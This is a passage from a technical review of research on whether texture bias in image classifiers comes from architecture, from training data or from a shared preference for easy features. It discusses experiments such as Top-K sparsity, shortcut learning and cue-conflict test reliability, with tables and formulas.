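The test with single cues is also uneven. Texture-only images contain far more texture than the training images did, while shape-only images have a surface that never appeared in training. Kayyam filled the whole image with texture to avoid giving away the shape, and notes that it is hard to remove shape while keeping texture. The conflict images don't have this imbalance, so they are better evidence. Another experiment could make the textures faint and the shapes very different. If the same CNN then followed shape, the preference would depend on the images more than on convolution.

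Kayyam accepts that networks prefer features that are easy to extract, but replies that architecture, objective and optimization determine which features are easy. This is reasonable, but it gives up the claim that convolution in particular is responsible for texture bias. The abstract of Kayyam's paper, *Position: Evidence and Implications of Texture Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, rejects only the idea that data or optimization "alone" explains the bias, and the experiment is compatible with that milder claim.

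### Whether augmentation leaves the mechanism intact

Kayyam argues that augmentation changes a network's behaviour but leaves the source of its texture bias in place. A CNN trained on altered images may ignore texture in researchers' tests, but it still has the same filters and pooling, so Kayyam expects the bias to return when the images change.

The ResNet-50 trained on stylized images behaved this way when it went back to texture after further training on photographs. But texture is useful for classifying photographs, so the data view predicts the same reversal. Stronger evidence for the architecture view would be a shape-biased CNN that drifted back to texture during training on images where neither cue was more reliable or easier to extract. The networks trained on the developmental visual diet are evidence against the architecture view, since they kept their shape preference as the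 images became sharper.

"Mechanism" can also mean either the architecture or the learned weights. Augmentation changes the weights, which determine which patterns the filters detect and how much each one counts, but not the size of the filters or the pooling rule. Kayyam's own experiment can't show whether such changes are superficial, because none of the networks were trained with augmentation.

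### Keeping only the strongest responses

Better evidence for architecture comes from experiments that change the network and leave the images alone. Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity*, took their idea from the visual cortex, where only a few neurons respond strongly to any one image. In a CNN, each filter produces a map of responses called a channel. Their Top-K operation keeps the strongest responses in each channel and sets the others to zero:

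$$\text{TopK}(X_i)(p) = \begin{cases} X_i(p) & \text{if } |X_i(p)| \ge t_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $X_i(p)$ is the response of channel $i$ at position $p$ and $t_i$ is the size of the $K$-th strongest response in that channel. The operation has no weights to learn and works much like an activation function, so it counts as part of the architecture.

Li and colleagues first added Top-K, which keeps only the strongest responses, to AlexNet and VGG16 networks that had already been trained, without changing any weights. When they kept the top 10% or 20% of responses, shape bias roughly matched or exceeded that of leading vision transformers, although scores varied widely between object classes. The same learned weights can therefore produce different preferences. But shape bias may have risen partly because texture information was lost, since Li and colleagues found that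 the weak responses Top-K deletes carry mainly texture and colour.

Their training experiment is more convincing. They trained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on two sets of ten ImageNet classes, with and without a Top-K layer that kept 20% of the responses. They used the same optimizer settings for both versions and ran each experiment three times. The test images included photographs repainted in unrelated styles.

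| ResNet-18 | Set 1, photographs | Set 1, repainted | Set 2, photographs | Set 2, repainted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.8% | 49.3% | 81.3% | 52.4% |
| With Top-K | 89.4% | 55.4% | 83.4% | 59.7% |
| With Top-K, strengths averaged | 84.9% | 56.8% | 75.5% | 53.1% |

With the same training images, the Top-K layer improved accuracy on repainted pictures by 6 to 7 points. Accuracy on photographs also rose by about 2 points, so general improvement may account for part of the gain. In the last row, the researchers replaced the strong responses in each channel with their average, which leaves only the positions of those responses and one number per channel. The gain on repainted pictures remained in the first set but almost vanished in the second, so the positions seem to carry much, but perhaps not all, of the shape information.

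This is good but limited evidence that architecture has a causal effect. Li and colleagues chose classes with distinctive shapes, and accuracy on repainted pictures measures how well a network classifies them without the usual texture, not which cue it uses when two cues both work.

Kayyam's sparse CNN did have that choice. It was substantially more accurate than the ordinary CNN on the conflict and shape-only images, and no worse on images like those in training. But sparsity brought no improvement on textured MNIST and FashionMNIST. Kayyam concludes that suppressing local responses doesn't by itself create a representation of global shape. The failure also means that the same architectural change can have different effects depending on the training images.

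### Wider pooling with frozen weights

Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, changed the pooling in ResNeXt-50, another relative of ResNet-50. A 3-by-3 pooling window normally compares nine adjacent positions. With a dilation of 2, it takes every other position, so its nine samples span a 5-by-5 area. The researchers froze all of the network's convolutional weights and retrained only the final classifier, on six small datasets.

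They also tested a network that two of them had earlier trained on ImageNet with a dilation of 3 in its 3-by-3 convolutional filters. To estimate how much each dataset depends on shape, they smoothed away fine texture and measured how similar the images remained to the originals. A similarity close to 1 means the images had little texture to remove.

| Dataset | Similarity after smoothing | Standard network | Wider pooling | Wider filters |
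|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 0.999 | 54.5% | 53.6% | 57.6% |
| Silhouettes | 0.989 | 92.9% | 93.4% | 95.0% |
| Anime faces | 0.821 | 70.8% | 69.2% | 75.1% |
| Traffic signs | 0.810 | 84.7% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| Textures | 0.709 | 46.6% | 42.9% | 46.8% |
| Dog breeds | 0.699 | 71.5% | 58.7% | 45.0% |

Sawada and colleagues interpret the pooling results as a shift towards shape, but the evidence is thin. Accuracy rose on only two datasets, by 0.5 points on silhouettes (about 7 of 1,400 images) and 1.7 points on traffic signs (about 16 of 953). It fell on sketches, which a shift towards shape should have helped most. The frozen filters had learned to work with the original pooling, so changing it could have made their output less useful, especially for telling dog breeds apart. The researchers did not run a cue-conflict test, which might have shown whether the network was using shape more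 or texture less.

The results for the network with wider filters fit the architectural view better. Its accuracy rose by 1 to 4 points on all four datasets with relatively little texture and fell by 26.5 points on dog breeds. Its filters had adapted to the wider spacing during training, which may be why it did better than the network with altered pooling. But this comparison also measures accuracy on new tasks, not which of two conflicting cues the network follows.

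### Designs meant to capture whole shapes

Kayyam recommends three kinds of architecture. Equivariant networks build in symmetries, so that rotating the input, for example, changes the features predictably. Recurrent networks might be better at joining fragments of an outline. Capsule networks represent parts together with their spatial relation to the whole, which pooling discards.

Capsule networks should therefore be a good test of the pooling argument, but *Are Capsule Networks Texture or Shape Biased?* reports that several versions were not consistently more shape-biased, as theory had suggested they would be. The evidence for recurrence is slightly stronger. The recurrent CORnet-R had a higher shape bias than two related models, though the comparison didn't control for training.

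Doshi and colleagues (2025) tested whole-shape recognition more strictly in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. They used pairs of images made from the same 16 square pieces, which form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another, so only the arrangement can distinguish the two animals. A BagNet performed at chance, as the locality argument predicts, and the best vision transformers did much worse when the researchers stopped distant patches from exchanging information. But the highest scores came from transformers trained either without labels or on images paired with text. Transformers trained on labels scored lower even when they were about as accurate on ordinary images, so long-range connections don't ensure that a network learns whole shapes.

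## The case that most deep networks favour the easiest feature

Kayyam's CNN, vision transformer and multilayer perceptron process images in very different ways, yet all three classified striped squares and dotted circles by texture. Some researchers see such agreement as the main fact to explain. They argue that nonlinear networks of many designs prefer features that are easy to extract, and that the training data determine which features are easy.

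### A training set in which every cue works

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, tested whether different networks rely on the same cue when all the cues are equally reliable. They used drawings of a single object on a black background. The object's colour, shape, size and orientation each had three possible values, and in the training set these attributes changed together. For example, all the red objects might be small ellipses at one angle, and all the blue ones large squares at another. A network could therefore label every training image correctly using any one of the four attributes.

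The test images contained every combination of the attributes. The researchers measured reliance on colour by counting how often the network's answer matched the label paired with the object's colour in training, and did the same for the other attributes. A network that uses only colour scores 100% for colour and 33.3% for each other attribute, because each of those corresponds to the same label as the colour in a third of the combinations.

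The researchers trained a fully connected network, a 20-layer ResNet and a vision transformer, ten times each from different starting weights. All three relied on colour far more than anything else, with scores near 100%. In the fully connected network and the transformer, the other attributes scored only what they would if the network used colour alone. The ResNet also relied somewhat on size, shape and orientation, in that order. When the researchers left colour out, size became the main cue. On photographs of faces, all three networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, but none of these fully accounted for the networks' accuracy, so they must also have used some other cue.

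This is good evidence of a shared preference, especially because the transformer was trained with a different optimizer from the other two. It doesn't show that networks favour colour in general. The objects were white, red, green or blue, so a single pixel inside the object was enough to identify its colour, whereas identifying orientation requires comparing many pixels. Colours that were hard to tell apart might have ranked lower.

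*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment by Shah and colleagues (2020) that found an equally extreme preference. Each image joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph. In one class a 0 always appeared with a car, and in the other a 1 always appeared with a truck. The networks based their answers entirely on the digit, and replacing the photograph made no difference. Using larger networks, adding regularization or combining several networks did not change this.

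### Simple rules and the space of weights

Scimeca and colleagues explain their ranking by simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to fit their training data with simple functions. They measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that carries out a rule. This can't be computed exactly, so they estimated it by finding the smallest version of their ResNet that could learn each attribute with less than 1% training error. Colour took about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600. Orientation needed more than 273,000, and none of the networks they tried could learn it fully. The ResNet preferred the attributes in the same order.

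The link between simplicity and preference comes from earlier work on networks with random weights. The probability $P(f)$ that randomly chosen weights produce a function $f$ has an approximate upper limit,

$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b} ,$$

where $K(f)$ is the function's complexity and $a > 0$ and $b$ are constants that don't depend on $f$. Complex functions therefore take up little of the space of possible weights. If simple functions take up much more of it, training is more likely to end at one of them. The formula doesn't prove this, since it is only an upper limit and training doesn't choose weights at random.

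Scimeca and colleagues therefore also looked at trained networks. They trained a ResNet on all combinations of the attributes, labelled by a single attribute so that it had to rely on that one. They then shifted its weights by a random amount and retrained it on the ambiguous images. A network that started near a colour rule returned to colour even after a large shift. Networks that started near the other rules moved towards colour as the shift grew. By this measure, colour took up the most space and orientation the least, but shape took up more than size, the reverse of their order in the networks' preferences. The volume explanation therefore fits the top and bottom of the ranking better than the middle.

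*Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), a paper on how networks change during training, suggests that networks may instead favour frequent patterns, many of which happen to be simple. Every training image contained all four cues, so it isn't obvious how frequency could fully explain the colour result. At the pixel level, however, the colour pattern did recur more often, because red looks the same in every red object, whereas a triangle appears in many positions.

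### Separating predictivity from availability

When all cues are perfectly reliable, an experiment can't show how much reliability a network will give up for an easier feature. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, built datasets in which they could control both properties. Each example has a label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$, and two hidden numbers, a shortcut feature $z_s$ and a core feature $z_c$. Each number comes from a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean $y\mu_s$ or $y\mu_c$, so its sign is a guess at the label. The guess is right with probability

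$$\rho_i = \Pr\big(\text{sign}(z_i) = y\big) = \Phi(\mu_i) ,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This probability is the feature's predictivity.

The network receives neither number directly. It receives a list of 100 numbers,

$$x = \alpha_s w_s z_s + \alpha_c w_c z_c ,$$

where $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions of length 1. The amplification $\alpha_i$ controls how strongly feature $i$ appears in the input, and the ratio $\alpha_s/\alpha_c$ sets how available the shortcut is relative to the core feature. The researchers could also make a feature less available by passing it through layers of a random network, which the trained network would have to undo.

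In the version with amplification alone, a weighted sum of the inputs can recover either feature. Because the two rules are equally simple, the kind of complexity that Scimeca and colleagues estimated can't explain a preference between them, and availability is therefore a broader idea than simplicity.

Some reliance on a less predictive feature is reasonable, because it can still add information. The researchers therefore compared each network with a statistically optimal classifier for the same data. They tested both on a grid of 900 combinations of $z_s$ and $z_c$ and calculated

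$$\text{reliance} = \frac{2}{n}\left(\Big|\sum_i \hat y_i\,\text{sign}(z_{s,i})\Big| - \Big|\sum_i \hat y_i\,\text{sign}(z_{c,i})\Big|\right) ,$$

where $n$ is the number of test points and $\hat y_i$ is 1 if the classifier assigns point $i$ to the positive class and 0 otherwise. The result is 1 for a classifier that uses only the shortcut and $-1$ for one that uses only the core feature. Shortcut bias is the network's reliance minus that of the optimal classifier.

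In most of the experiments, the core feature had a predictivity of 0.90, and the two features correlated at 0.6 within each class. If the shortcut's predictivity is 0.85, the optimal classifier gives the core feature about 2.5 times as much weight as the shortcut. In contrast, an eight-layer fully connected network with ReLU activations (which set negative values to zero) favoured the more amplified feature when the two were equally predictive. With enough amplification, it favoured the shortcut even though the shortcut was less predictive.

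Architecture affected the size of the shortcut bias. When the shortcut was amplified 64 times relative to the core feature, deeper networks had a larger bias on the same data. In another test, with equally predictive features, networks with nonlinear activations (ReLU or tanh) had a larger bias than networks without them, which were close to the optimal classifier. These results support the view that nonlinear networks share a preference for shortcuts, but they also show that engineers can strengthen or weaken it by changing the design.

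### What the theory predicts

Hermann and colleagues then analysed a fully connected network with one very wide hidden layer. In the limit of infinite width, training such a network is equivalent to kernel regression, a simpler method that predicts a label by comparing a new input with the training inputs. The activation function determines the comparison formula, called the neural tangent kernel.

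They asked how the learned function would change if one feature became slightly more or less amplified. Their sensitivity $\zeta_i$ is a derivative of the match between the old function and the new one with respect to the scale of feature $i$. For a linear network, $|\zeta_s| - |\zeta_c|$ is zero for derivatives of every order, so amplification creates no preference. For a ReLU network the first eight derivatives are also equal, but the ninth gives

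$$|\zeta_s| - |\zeta_c| = 5670\,\frac{(\alpha_s\alpha_c\mu_s\mu_c)^8\,(\alpha_s^2\mu_s^2 - \alpha_c^2\mu_c^2)}{(\alpha_s^2\mu_s^2 + \alpha_c^2\mu_c^2)^9} .$$

Everything in this expression is positive except possibly the difference in the second bracket, so the network favours the shortcut when $\alpha_s\mu_s > \alpha_c\mu_c$ and the core feature when the inequality is reversed.

For example, a core feature with a predictivity of 0.90 has $\mu_c \approx 1.28$, and a shortcut with a predictivity of 0.85 has $\mu_s \approx 1.04$. The network favours the shortcut when

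$$\frac{\alpha_s}{\alpha_c} > \frac{1.28}{1.04} \approx 1.24 .$$

The amplification has to be slightly more than 1.2, and 1.3 is enough. A much weaker shortcut, with a predictivity of 0.60, has $\mu_s \approx 0.25$, so it has to be amplified about five times.

The theorem gives the direction of the preference but not its size. The expression shrinks towards zero as the shortcut's amplification grows without limit, whereas the shortcut bias increased with availability in the researchers' image experiments. The threshold is also only a rough guide, because the proof assumes a very wide network with one hidden layer, replaces the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation, and assumes that examples of each class vary very little. With so little variation, both features would predict the label almost perfectly, but a predictivity of 0.90 or 0.85 requires the larger variation used in the experiments.

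Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, call the assumption of small variation risky. They show that it hides a way in which linear networks can also favour shortcuts. Suppose the training examples form clusters whose centres lie in perpendicular directions, and the network minimizes squared error. The weight it gives to the direction of cluster $k$ has size

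$$|w_k| = \frac{\pi_k m_k}{V + \pi_k m_k^2} ,$$

where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the examples, $m_k$ is the distance of its centre from zero and $V$ is the average variance within clusters. If $V = 0$, the share cancels out. But with $V = 1$ and $m_k = 1$, a cluster containing 47.5% of the examples gets a weight of about 0.32 and one containing 2.5% gets about 0.02. A linear network can therefore neglect the rare examples in which the shortcut fails.

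This is consistent with the amplification experiments, in which linear networks had little bias even though the examples varied considerably. So a linear network can avoid one cause of shortcut preferences and still be affected by another.

### Birds and backgrounds

Hermann and colleagues tested the idea on images by representing the shortcut feature as a circle and the core feature as a square, each coloured according to its feature's value. A ResNet-18 relied too much on the circle when the circle was larger than the square, and still did when the circle was four times larger but less predictive. The textured backgrounds of many cue-conflict images may give texture a similar advantage.

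They also trained a ResNet-18 to tell waterbirds from landbirds in Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. The bird predicted the label 99% of the time, and they varied how often the background did. As the background became more predictive, accuracy fell sharply on images where the bird and background did not match. The background would have affected an optimal classifier much less.

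This comparison alone doesn't establish that the background is easier to extract, because the researchers inferred its availability from the network's reliance on it. In a more convincing experiment, they kept the background equally predictive but made it less available by enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background or turning the background grey. With each change, the network classified more of the conflicting images by the bird. Noise and blur in the background had similar effects. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet was also sensitive to such changes, even though the researchers retrained only its final layer. All of these image tests used ResNets, so they are weak evidence of how widely architectures share the preference.

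### How reliable the easy cue is early in training

If data determine which feature a network uses, making an easy cue less reliable should reduce the network's reliance on it. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* by varying cue precision, their term for the share of training images in which texture matched the label.

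In their first task, a small CNN and a small vision transformer learned to name four shapes that also had textures. When texture was highly predictive, the CNN chose the texture on 88% of images where shape and texture conflicted, and the transformer did so on 94%. A CNN that the researchers first trained on shapes with random textures chose the shape on 81% of the conflicting images and the texture on 10%. Starting the transformer on a mixture of images that emphasized the objects' structure raised its shape answers from 4% to 64%.

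They also laid artificial textures over CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They trained a small CNN and a ResNet-18 at different levels of cue precision, then trained both further on images in which texture was a highly reliable shortcut. The table shows the networks' average answers on images where object and texture disagreed.

| Texture matches label in early training | Object answers, before further training | Texture answers, before further training | Object answers, after one pass | Texture answers, after one pass |
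|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 30.5% | 6.8% | 4.7% | 82.7% |
| 25% | 24.3% | 29.0% | 1.7% | 94.1% |
| 50% | 15.4% | 55.8% | 0.6% | 98.1% |
| 75% | 8.8% | 74.7% | 0.2% | 99.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The row for 75% is the most relevant to the third view. The object always indicated the correct label and the texture did so only three times in four, yet the networks mostly followed the texture. But they were poor at recognising the objects, naming them in only 30.5% of the conflicting images even when texture was uninformative. A texture that was right 75% of the time may have been the best cue they could use.

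One pass through the shortcut-rich images removed most of the benefit of the earlier training, and after 48 passes every network chose the texture every time. Park and colleagues conclude that engineers must keep the shortcut unreliable throughout training. They also found that degrading the images didn't help if texture still predicted the label. This may explain why blur contributed so little in Lu and colleagues' developmental visual diet.

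The amount of data can matter as well as its composition. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels, counting both the rule and the information needed to correct its mistakes. Suppose a shortcut is right on 90% of examples, and a rule that is always right takes 1,000 more bits to describe. Correcting the shortcut's mistakes takes about 0.47 bits per example, so the rule that is always right gives a shorter total after about 2,100 examples. On a partly synthetic benchmark, networks moved from simple to complex features in the order this theory predicts. But if the shortcut makes no mistakes in training, as in the experiment by Scimeca and colleagues, the theory gives no reason to expect more examples of the same kind to make the network stop relying on it.

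### Whether ease is architecture under another name

The third view needs a measure of availability that doesn't depend on which feature the network ends up using, and existing measures only partly meet this requirement. Amplification is independent in this sense because the experimenters set it in advance. The parameter counts of Scimeca and colleagues are also independent, but they describe what is easy for a ResNet. Lim and colleagues measured availability in Waterbirds photographs by how well a labelling matched a network's kernel, and shortcut labels scored higher than the true labels. But they had found those shortcut labels by inspecting a trained network's predictions, so the result is partly circular.

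In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) give the strongest reason to attribute simplicity bias to architecture. They measured how complicated the outputs of untrained networks with random weights were. ReLU networks produced simple functions at any depth and with weights of any size. Networks with tanh, sine or Gaussian activations produced more complicated functions as their weights or depth increased. Because the networks were untrained, neither training data nor the optimizer could have caused the difference.

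The choice of activation also affected trained networks. The researchers showed them handwritten digits beside a band of colour, both of which predicted the label. They multiplied the input to each activation function by a constant. Increasing this constant makes tanh, sine and Gaussian networks favour more complicated functions. The networks learned the colour more easily with a small constant and the digit more easily with a medium one. Accuracy on the digit fell again at larger constants.

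The third view therefore doesn't apply to every possible network. Different architectures may share a preference for easy features partly because engineers have settled on similar components. Simplicity bias also doesn't necessarily explain every shortcut preference. Depth didn't affect the complexity of random ReLU networks, but it increased shortcut bias when Hermann and colleagues amplified one of two equally simple features.

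Even common architectures weigh predictivity and availability differently. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) compared transformers with multilayer perceptrons on strings of bits. The label depended on whether a hidden subset of the bits contained an odd number of ones. Longer strings made the feature less available, and random errors in the labels made it less predictive. Transformers performed better than perceptrons with label errors but worse with long strings. However, the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and different regularization, so the differences may not be due to architecture alone.

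Both types of network could still miss a perfect feature when easier ones were present. Paren combined one perfectly predictive string of bits with five shorter strings that were each right only 60% of the time. After training on 8,000 examples, both networks struggled to use the perfect string if it had 10 or more bits. When the weak strings had only two bits each, though, the networks failed only when the perfect string had 14.

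The optimizer may also change which feature a network favours. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) found that networks trained on coloured digits learned the colour before the digit, and that updating the weights on smaller batches of images reduced the shortcut bias. The paper's theory predicts that updates on the whole training set favour the shortcut and updates on small batches favour the core feature, but it assumes that the network already contains separate parts for each.

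In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) made the most direct attempt to change a network's preference through its architecture. They learned the activation function, representing it by about 50 points joined by straight lines. An inner loop trained a network with a fixed activation function, and an outer loop adjusted the function to improve accuracy on separate validation images. Each training image joined a handwritten digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph, and both predicted the label. An ordinary ReLU network used the digit and was no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. A network of the same kind with an activation function learned for photographs relied more on the photograph, although both parts of the training images still predicted the label.

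Even after the shift, the modified network was less accurate on photographs than a network trained on images where only the photograph predicted the label. With enough further training, the modified network went back to relying mainly on the digit. Teney and colleagues also needed validation images in which only the photograph was informative to find the new activation function, so the information about which feature to prefer came from data even though their method put the preference into the architecture.

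## Whether the shape-bias test measures a preference

Much of the evidence for all three views comes from the cue-conflict test, and researchers usually take a low score to mean that the network prefers texture. But a network might also classify by texture because the test images show it more clearly than shape. In that case the score depends on the images as well as the network, and a different set of images could give a different ranking of architectures or training methods.

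### Texture covers the whole picture

Wolff and Wolff, in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, tested how much the textured backgrounds matter. They kept the weights of an ordinary ResNet-50 fixed and changed only the cue-conflict images. The last two columns of the table show their scores multiplied by the share of images that the network classified by either cue.

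| Change to the test images | Shape bias | Shape answers | Texture answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4% | 14% | 52% |
| Landscape as background | 55.2% | 32% | 26% |
| White background | 66.3% | 44% | 22% |
| White background, incomplete shapes removed | 72.8% | 48% | 18% |
| White background, object at half size | 87.7% | 50% | 7% |
| White background, object at quarter size | 89.1% | 38% | 5% |

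A white background tripled the share of shape answers, so the network could recognise many shapes it had not given as answers for the original images. Shrinking the object raised the score further. Halving an object's width halves the length of its outline but cuts its textured area to a quarter. In the last row, however, the score rose slightly even though the network recognised fewer shapes.

Changing the test can move the shape-bias score about as much as changing the training. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, networks trained on stylized images gained about as much shape bias on the original test as ordinary networks gained when the researchers removed the background texture from the test images.

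Wolff and Wolff also varied the size of features during training. They trained ResNet-18s on artificial images that each contained two of ten features: three shapes, three textures and four colours. Either feature was enough to identify the image's class. On test images that combined features from different classes, the networks usually chose the class of the feature with more pixels. When they swapped the sizes of the largest and smallest features, the preference reversed. When they matched pixel counts, they found no strong preference for shape, texture or colour as such. The networks also relied less on features that varied more within a class, resembled a feature of another class or were missing from some training images.

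This is good evidence that networks follow the easiest feature, because the researchers set the pixel counts in advance. But how easy a feature is depends on more than its size. In another of their experiments, each handwritten digit came with a single extra pixel whose position indicated the class. The network relied on that pixel and ignored the digit. It used the digits only when the researchers restricted the training set to digits that looked very similar within each class.

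### Comparing pictures the way children do

In *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022) adapted a procedure from research on children. A child hears a made-up name for a new object and then decides which of two other objects has the same name. One matches the first object in shape and the other matches it in texture. To test a network, the researchers compared the lists of numbers it computed for the three images just before its final layer. They recorded a shape decision if the first image was closer to the shape match than to the texture match by this measure. Every trial counts under this method, and random guessing would give 50% shape decisions.

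They then faded the background of the cue-conflict images to white in steps. With the background fully textured, an ordinary ResNet-50 made shape decisions on only 2% of trials. With a white background, it made them on slightly more than half, and vision transformers made them on 70% to 80%. A ResNet-50 trained with DINO, a method that uses no labels and alters the training images with blur and colour changes, reached nearly 100%. The two ResNet-50s have the same architecture, so the gap between them must come from training.

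An untrained ResNet-50 also made many shape decisions, perhaps because the two matching shapes covered the same pixels. The researchers therefore moved the objects to random positions, and every network still chose shape more often than texture. The preference was weaker with 16 unfamiliar shapes and 16 unfamiliar textures, and some networks favoured texture when the objects were large. When these objects were in random positions, the untrained ResNet-50 chose shape about 50% of the time, and the one trained on ImageNet chose it more often. ImageNet training had evidently made the network more sensitive to shape in unfamiliar objects, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that ImageNet simply teaches texture. However, similar internal features don't guarantee that the final layer classifies by shape.

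Removing the background does not always produce a shape preference. Geirhos and colleagues and Baker and colleagues each filled plain silhouettes with another object's texture and found that CNNs still mostly followed the texture. Wolff and Wolff suggest that style transfer keeps contours inside the object, which a filled silhouette loses. Tartaglini and colleagues add that a patch cut from a photograph of another object can contain recognisable parts of that object. According to *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023), the networks that Baker and colleagues tested also did poorly on plain silhouettes and outline drawings. The shape answers on white backgrounds may therefore depend more on contours inside the object than on its overall outline.

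### Textures that people can't name

A fair test of preference needs two cues that are about equally recognisable. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in the original cue-conflict images. They named 78% of the shapes correctly but only 42% of the textures. In some images, though, the shape was hard to recognise, such as a bear that no longer looked like a bear when painted with a clock texture.

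The textures also contain pieces of shape. Style transfer copies the statistics of a picture's features, which can include contours. Kim and colleagues found that the better networks recognised a class from edges or silhouettes alone, the better they tended to recognise its supposed texture in the stylized images. Some texture answers may therefore depend on fragments of objects.

These faults complicate the comparison with people, who chose the shape far more often than CNNs did. Participants answered by clicking icons that resembled outlines, which may have encouraged them to look for shapes. Observers who were told to pick the texture still often picked the shape, perhaps because they could not identify the texture.

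The formula for shape bias adds another problem, because it drops the total number of correct answers. Kim and colleagues compare a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures with one that recognises 80% and 20%:

$$\frac{8}{8+2} = \frac{80}{80+20} = 0.8 .$$

Both have a shape bias of 80%, although the second is ten times better at recognising each cue.

The restriction to 16 categories further inflates the counts. If a network ranks "rabbit" first and "cat" second, the test can record "cat" because "rabbit" isn't one of the 16. For the ImageNet CNNs that Kim and colleagues tested, the network's unrestricted top-ranked answer matched the shape on 4% of images and the texture on 21%. Restricting the answers raised these figures to 20% and 30%. However, ResNet-50's score changed only slightly, from 19.4% to 22.2%.

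### Removing one feature at a time

Even with perfect images, the shape-bias test shows only which feature a network follows when shape and texture disagree. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) distinguishes this from how much ordinary recognition depends on each feature. A network could follow texture in every conflict and still need shape to classify most photographs.

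Burgert, Stoll and colleagues measured this dependence, or feature reliance, in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They weakened one feature at a time in ordinary photographs and recorded how much of its accuracy a network retained. To disrupt global shape, they cut each photograph into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces. To disrupt local shape, they did the same with a 6-by-6 grid, whose pieces are about 37 pixels wide. They suppressed texture with a bilateral filter, which averages nearby pixels of similar colour, smoothing surfaces while keeping strong edges. They removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale.

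They chose 50 photographs in each of 16 everyday categories and showed them to 20 people for a fifth of a second each. Each participant saw only one version of each photograph and answered by clicking a written name, which avoided the problem with icons. The table gives accuracy on the altered photographs as a share of accuracy on the originals. ConvNeXtV2 is a recent CNN, EfficientNet is a CNN designed to need little computation, and CLIP is a transformer trained to match images with captions.

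| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard recipe | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
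| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The standard ResNet-50 lost about a fifth of its accuracy when a filter smoothed the texture of the images, and almost three quarters when the researchers shuffled small pieces of them. Texture survives inside the pieces, so a network that relied mainly on texture should have lost less accuracy from the shuffling. In 88% of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a ResNet-50 depended more on local shape than on texture. The exceptions unsurprisingly included zebras, spider's webs and stone walls.

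Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs aren't inherently biased towards texture and that modern training can greatly reduce their dependence on local shape. The same architecture retained 28% of its accuracy with one training recipe and 62% with another, close to a vision transformer's 64%. There are several reasons to be cautious about this apparently strong evidence that training matters more than architecture.

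Most importantly, the method did not suppress the two features equally. In the researchers' measurements on 800 images, the bilateral filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. These percentages come from different measures and can't be compared exactly, but a network will seem less dependent on a feature that is still half present.

Shuffling also creates artificial borders between the pieces. As a control, the researchers drew these borders over unshuffled pictures. With an 8-by-8 grid, the standard ResNet-50's accuracy fell to 54% with borders alone and 7% with shuffling, so the borders don't explain the whole effect. But with a 4-by-4 grid, the modern ResNet-50's accuracy was 87% with borders alone and 84% with shuffling, so most of its small loss could have come from the borders.

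The modern recipe may have prepared the network for local-shape suppression, because it includes CutMix, an augmentation that pastes a rectangle from one training image into another. According to the researchers' list of training settings, every network that retained more than 60% of its accuracy under this suppression had trained with CutMix or a similar mixture. The four networks trained without such mixing retained between 22% and 42%, and ConvMixer, a CNN trained with it, retained 44%. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that similarities between augmentation and suppression may affect their results. The modern ResNet-50 also trained for 600 passes through the data instead of 100 and used a different optimizer, so its improvement from 28% to 62% can't be attributed to augmentation alone.

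Finally, they counted an answer as correct only if the network gave the category a probability above 0.5. Counting the most probable answer instead raised the retained accuracy under local-shape suppression from 28% to 36% for the standard ResNet-50, and from 65% to 75% for ConvNeXtV2. The networks ranked in the same order, but the gap between ConvNeXtV2 and people nearly disappeared.

### The same network on photographs, tissue and farmland

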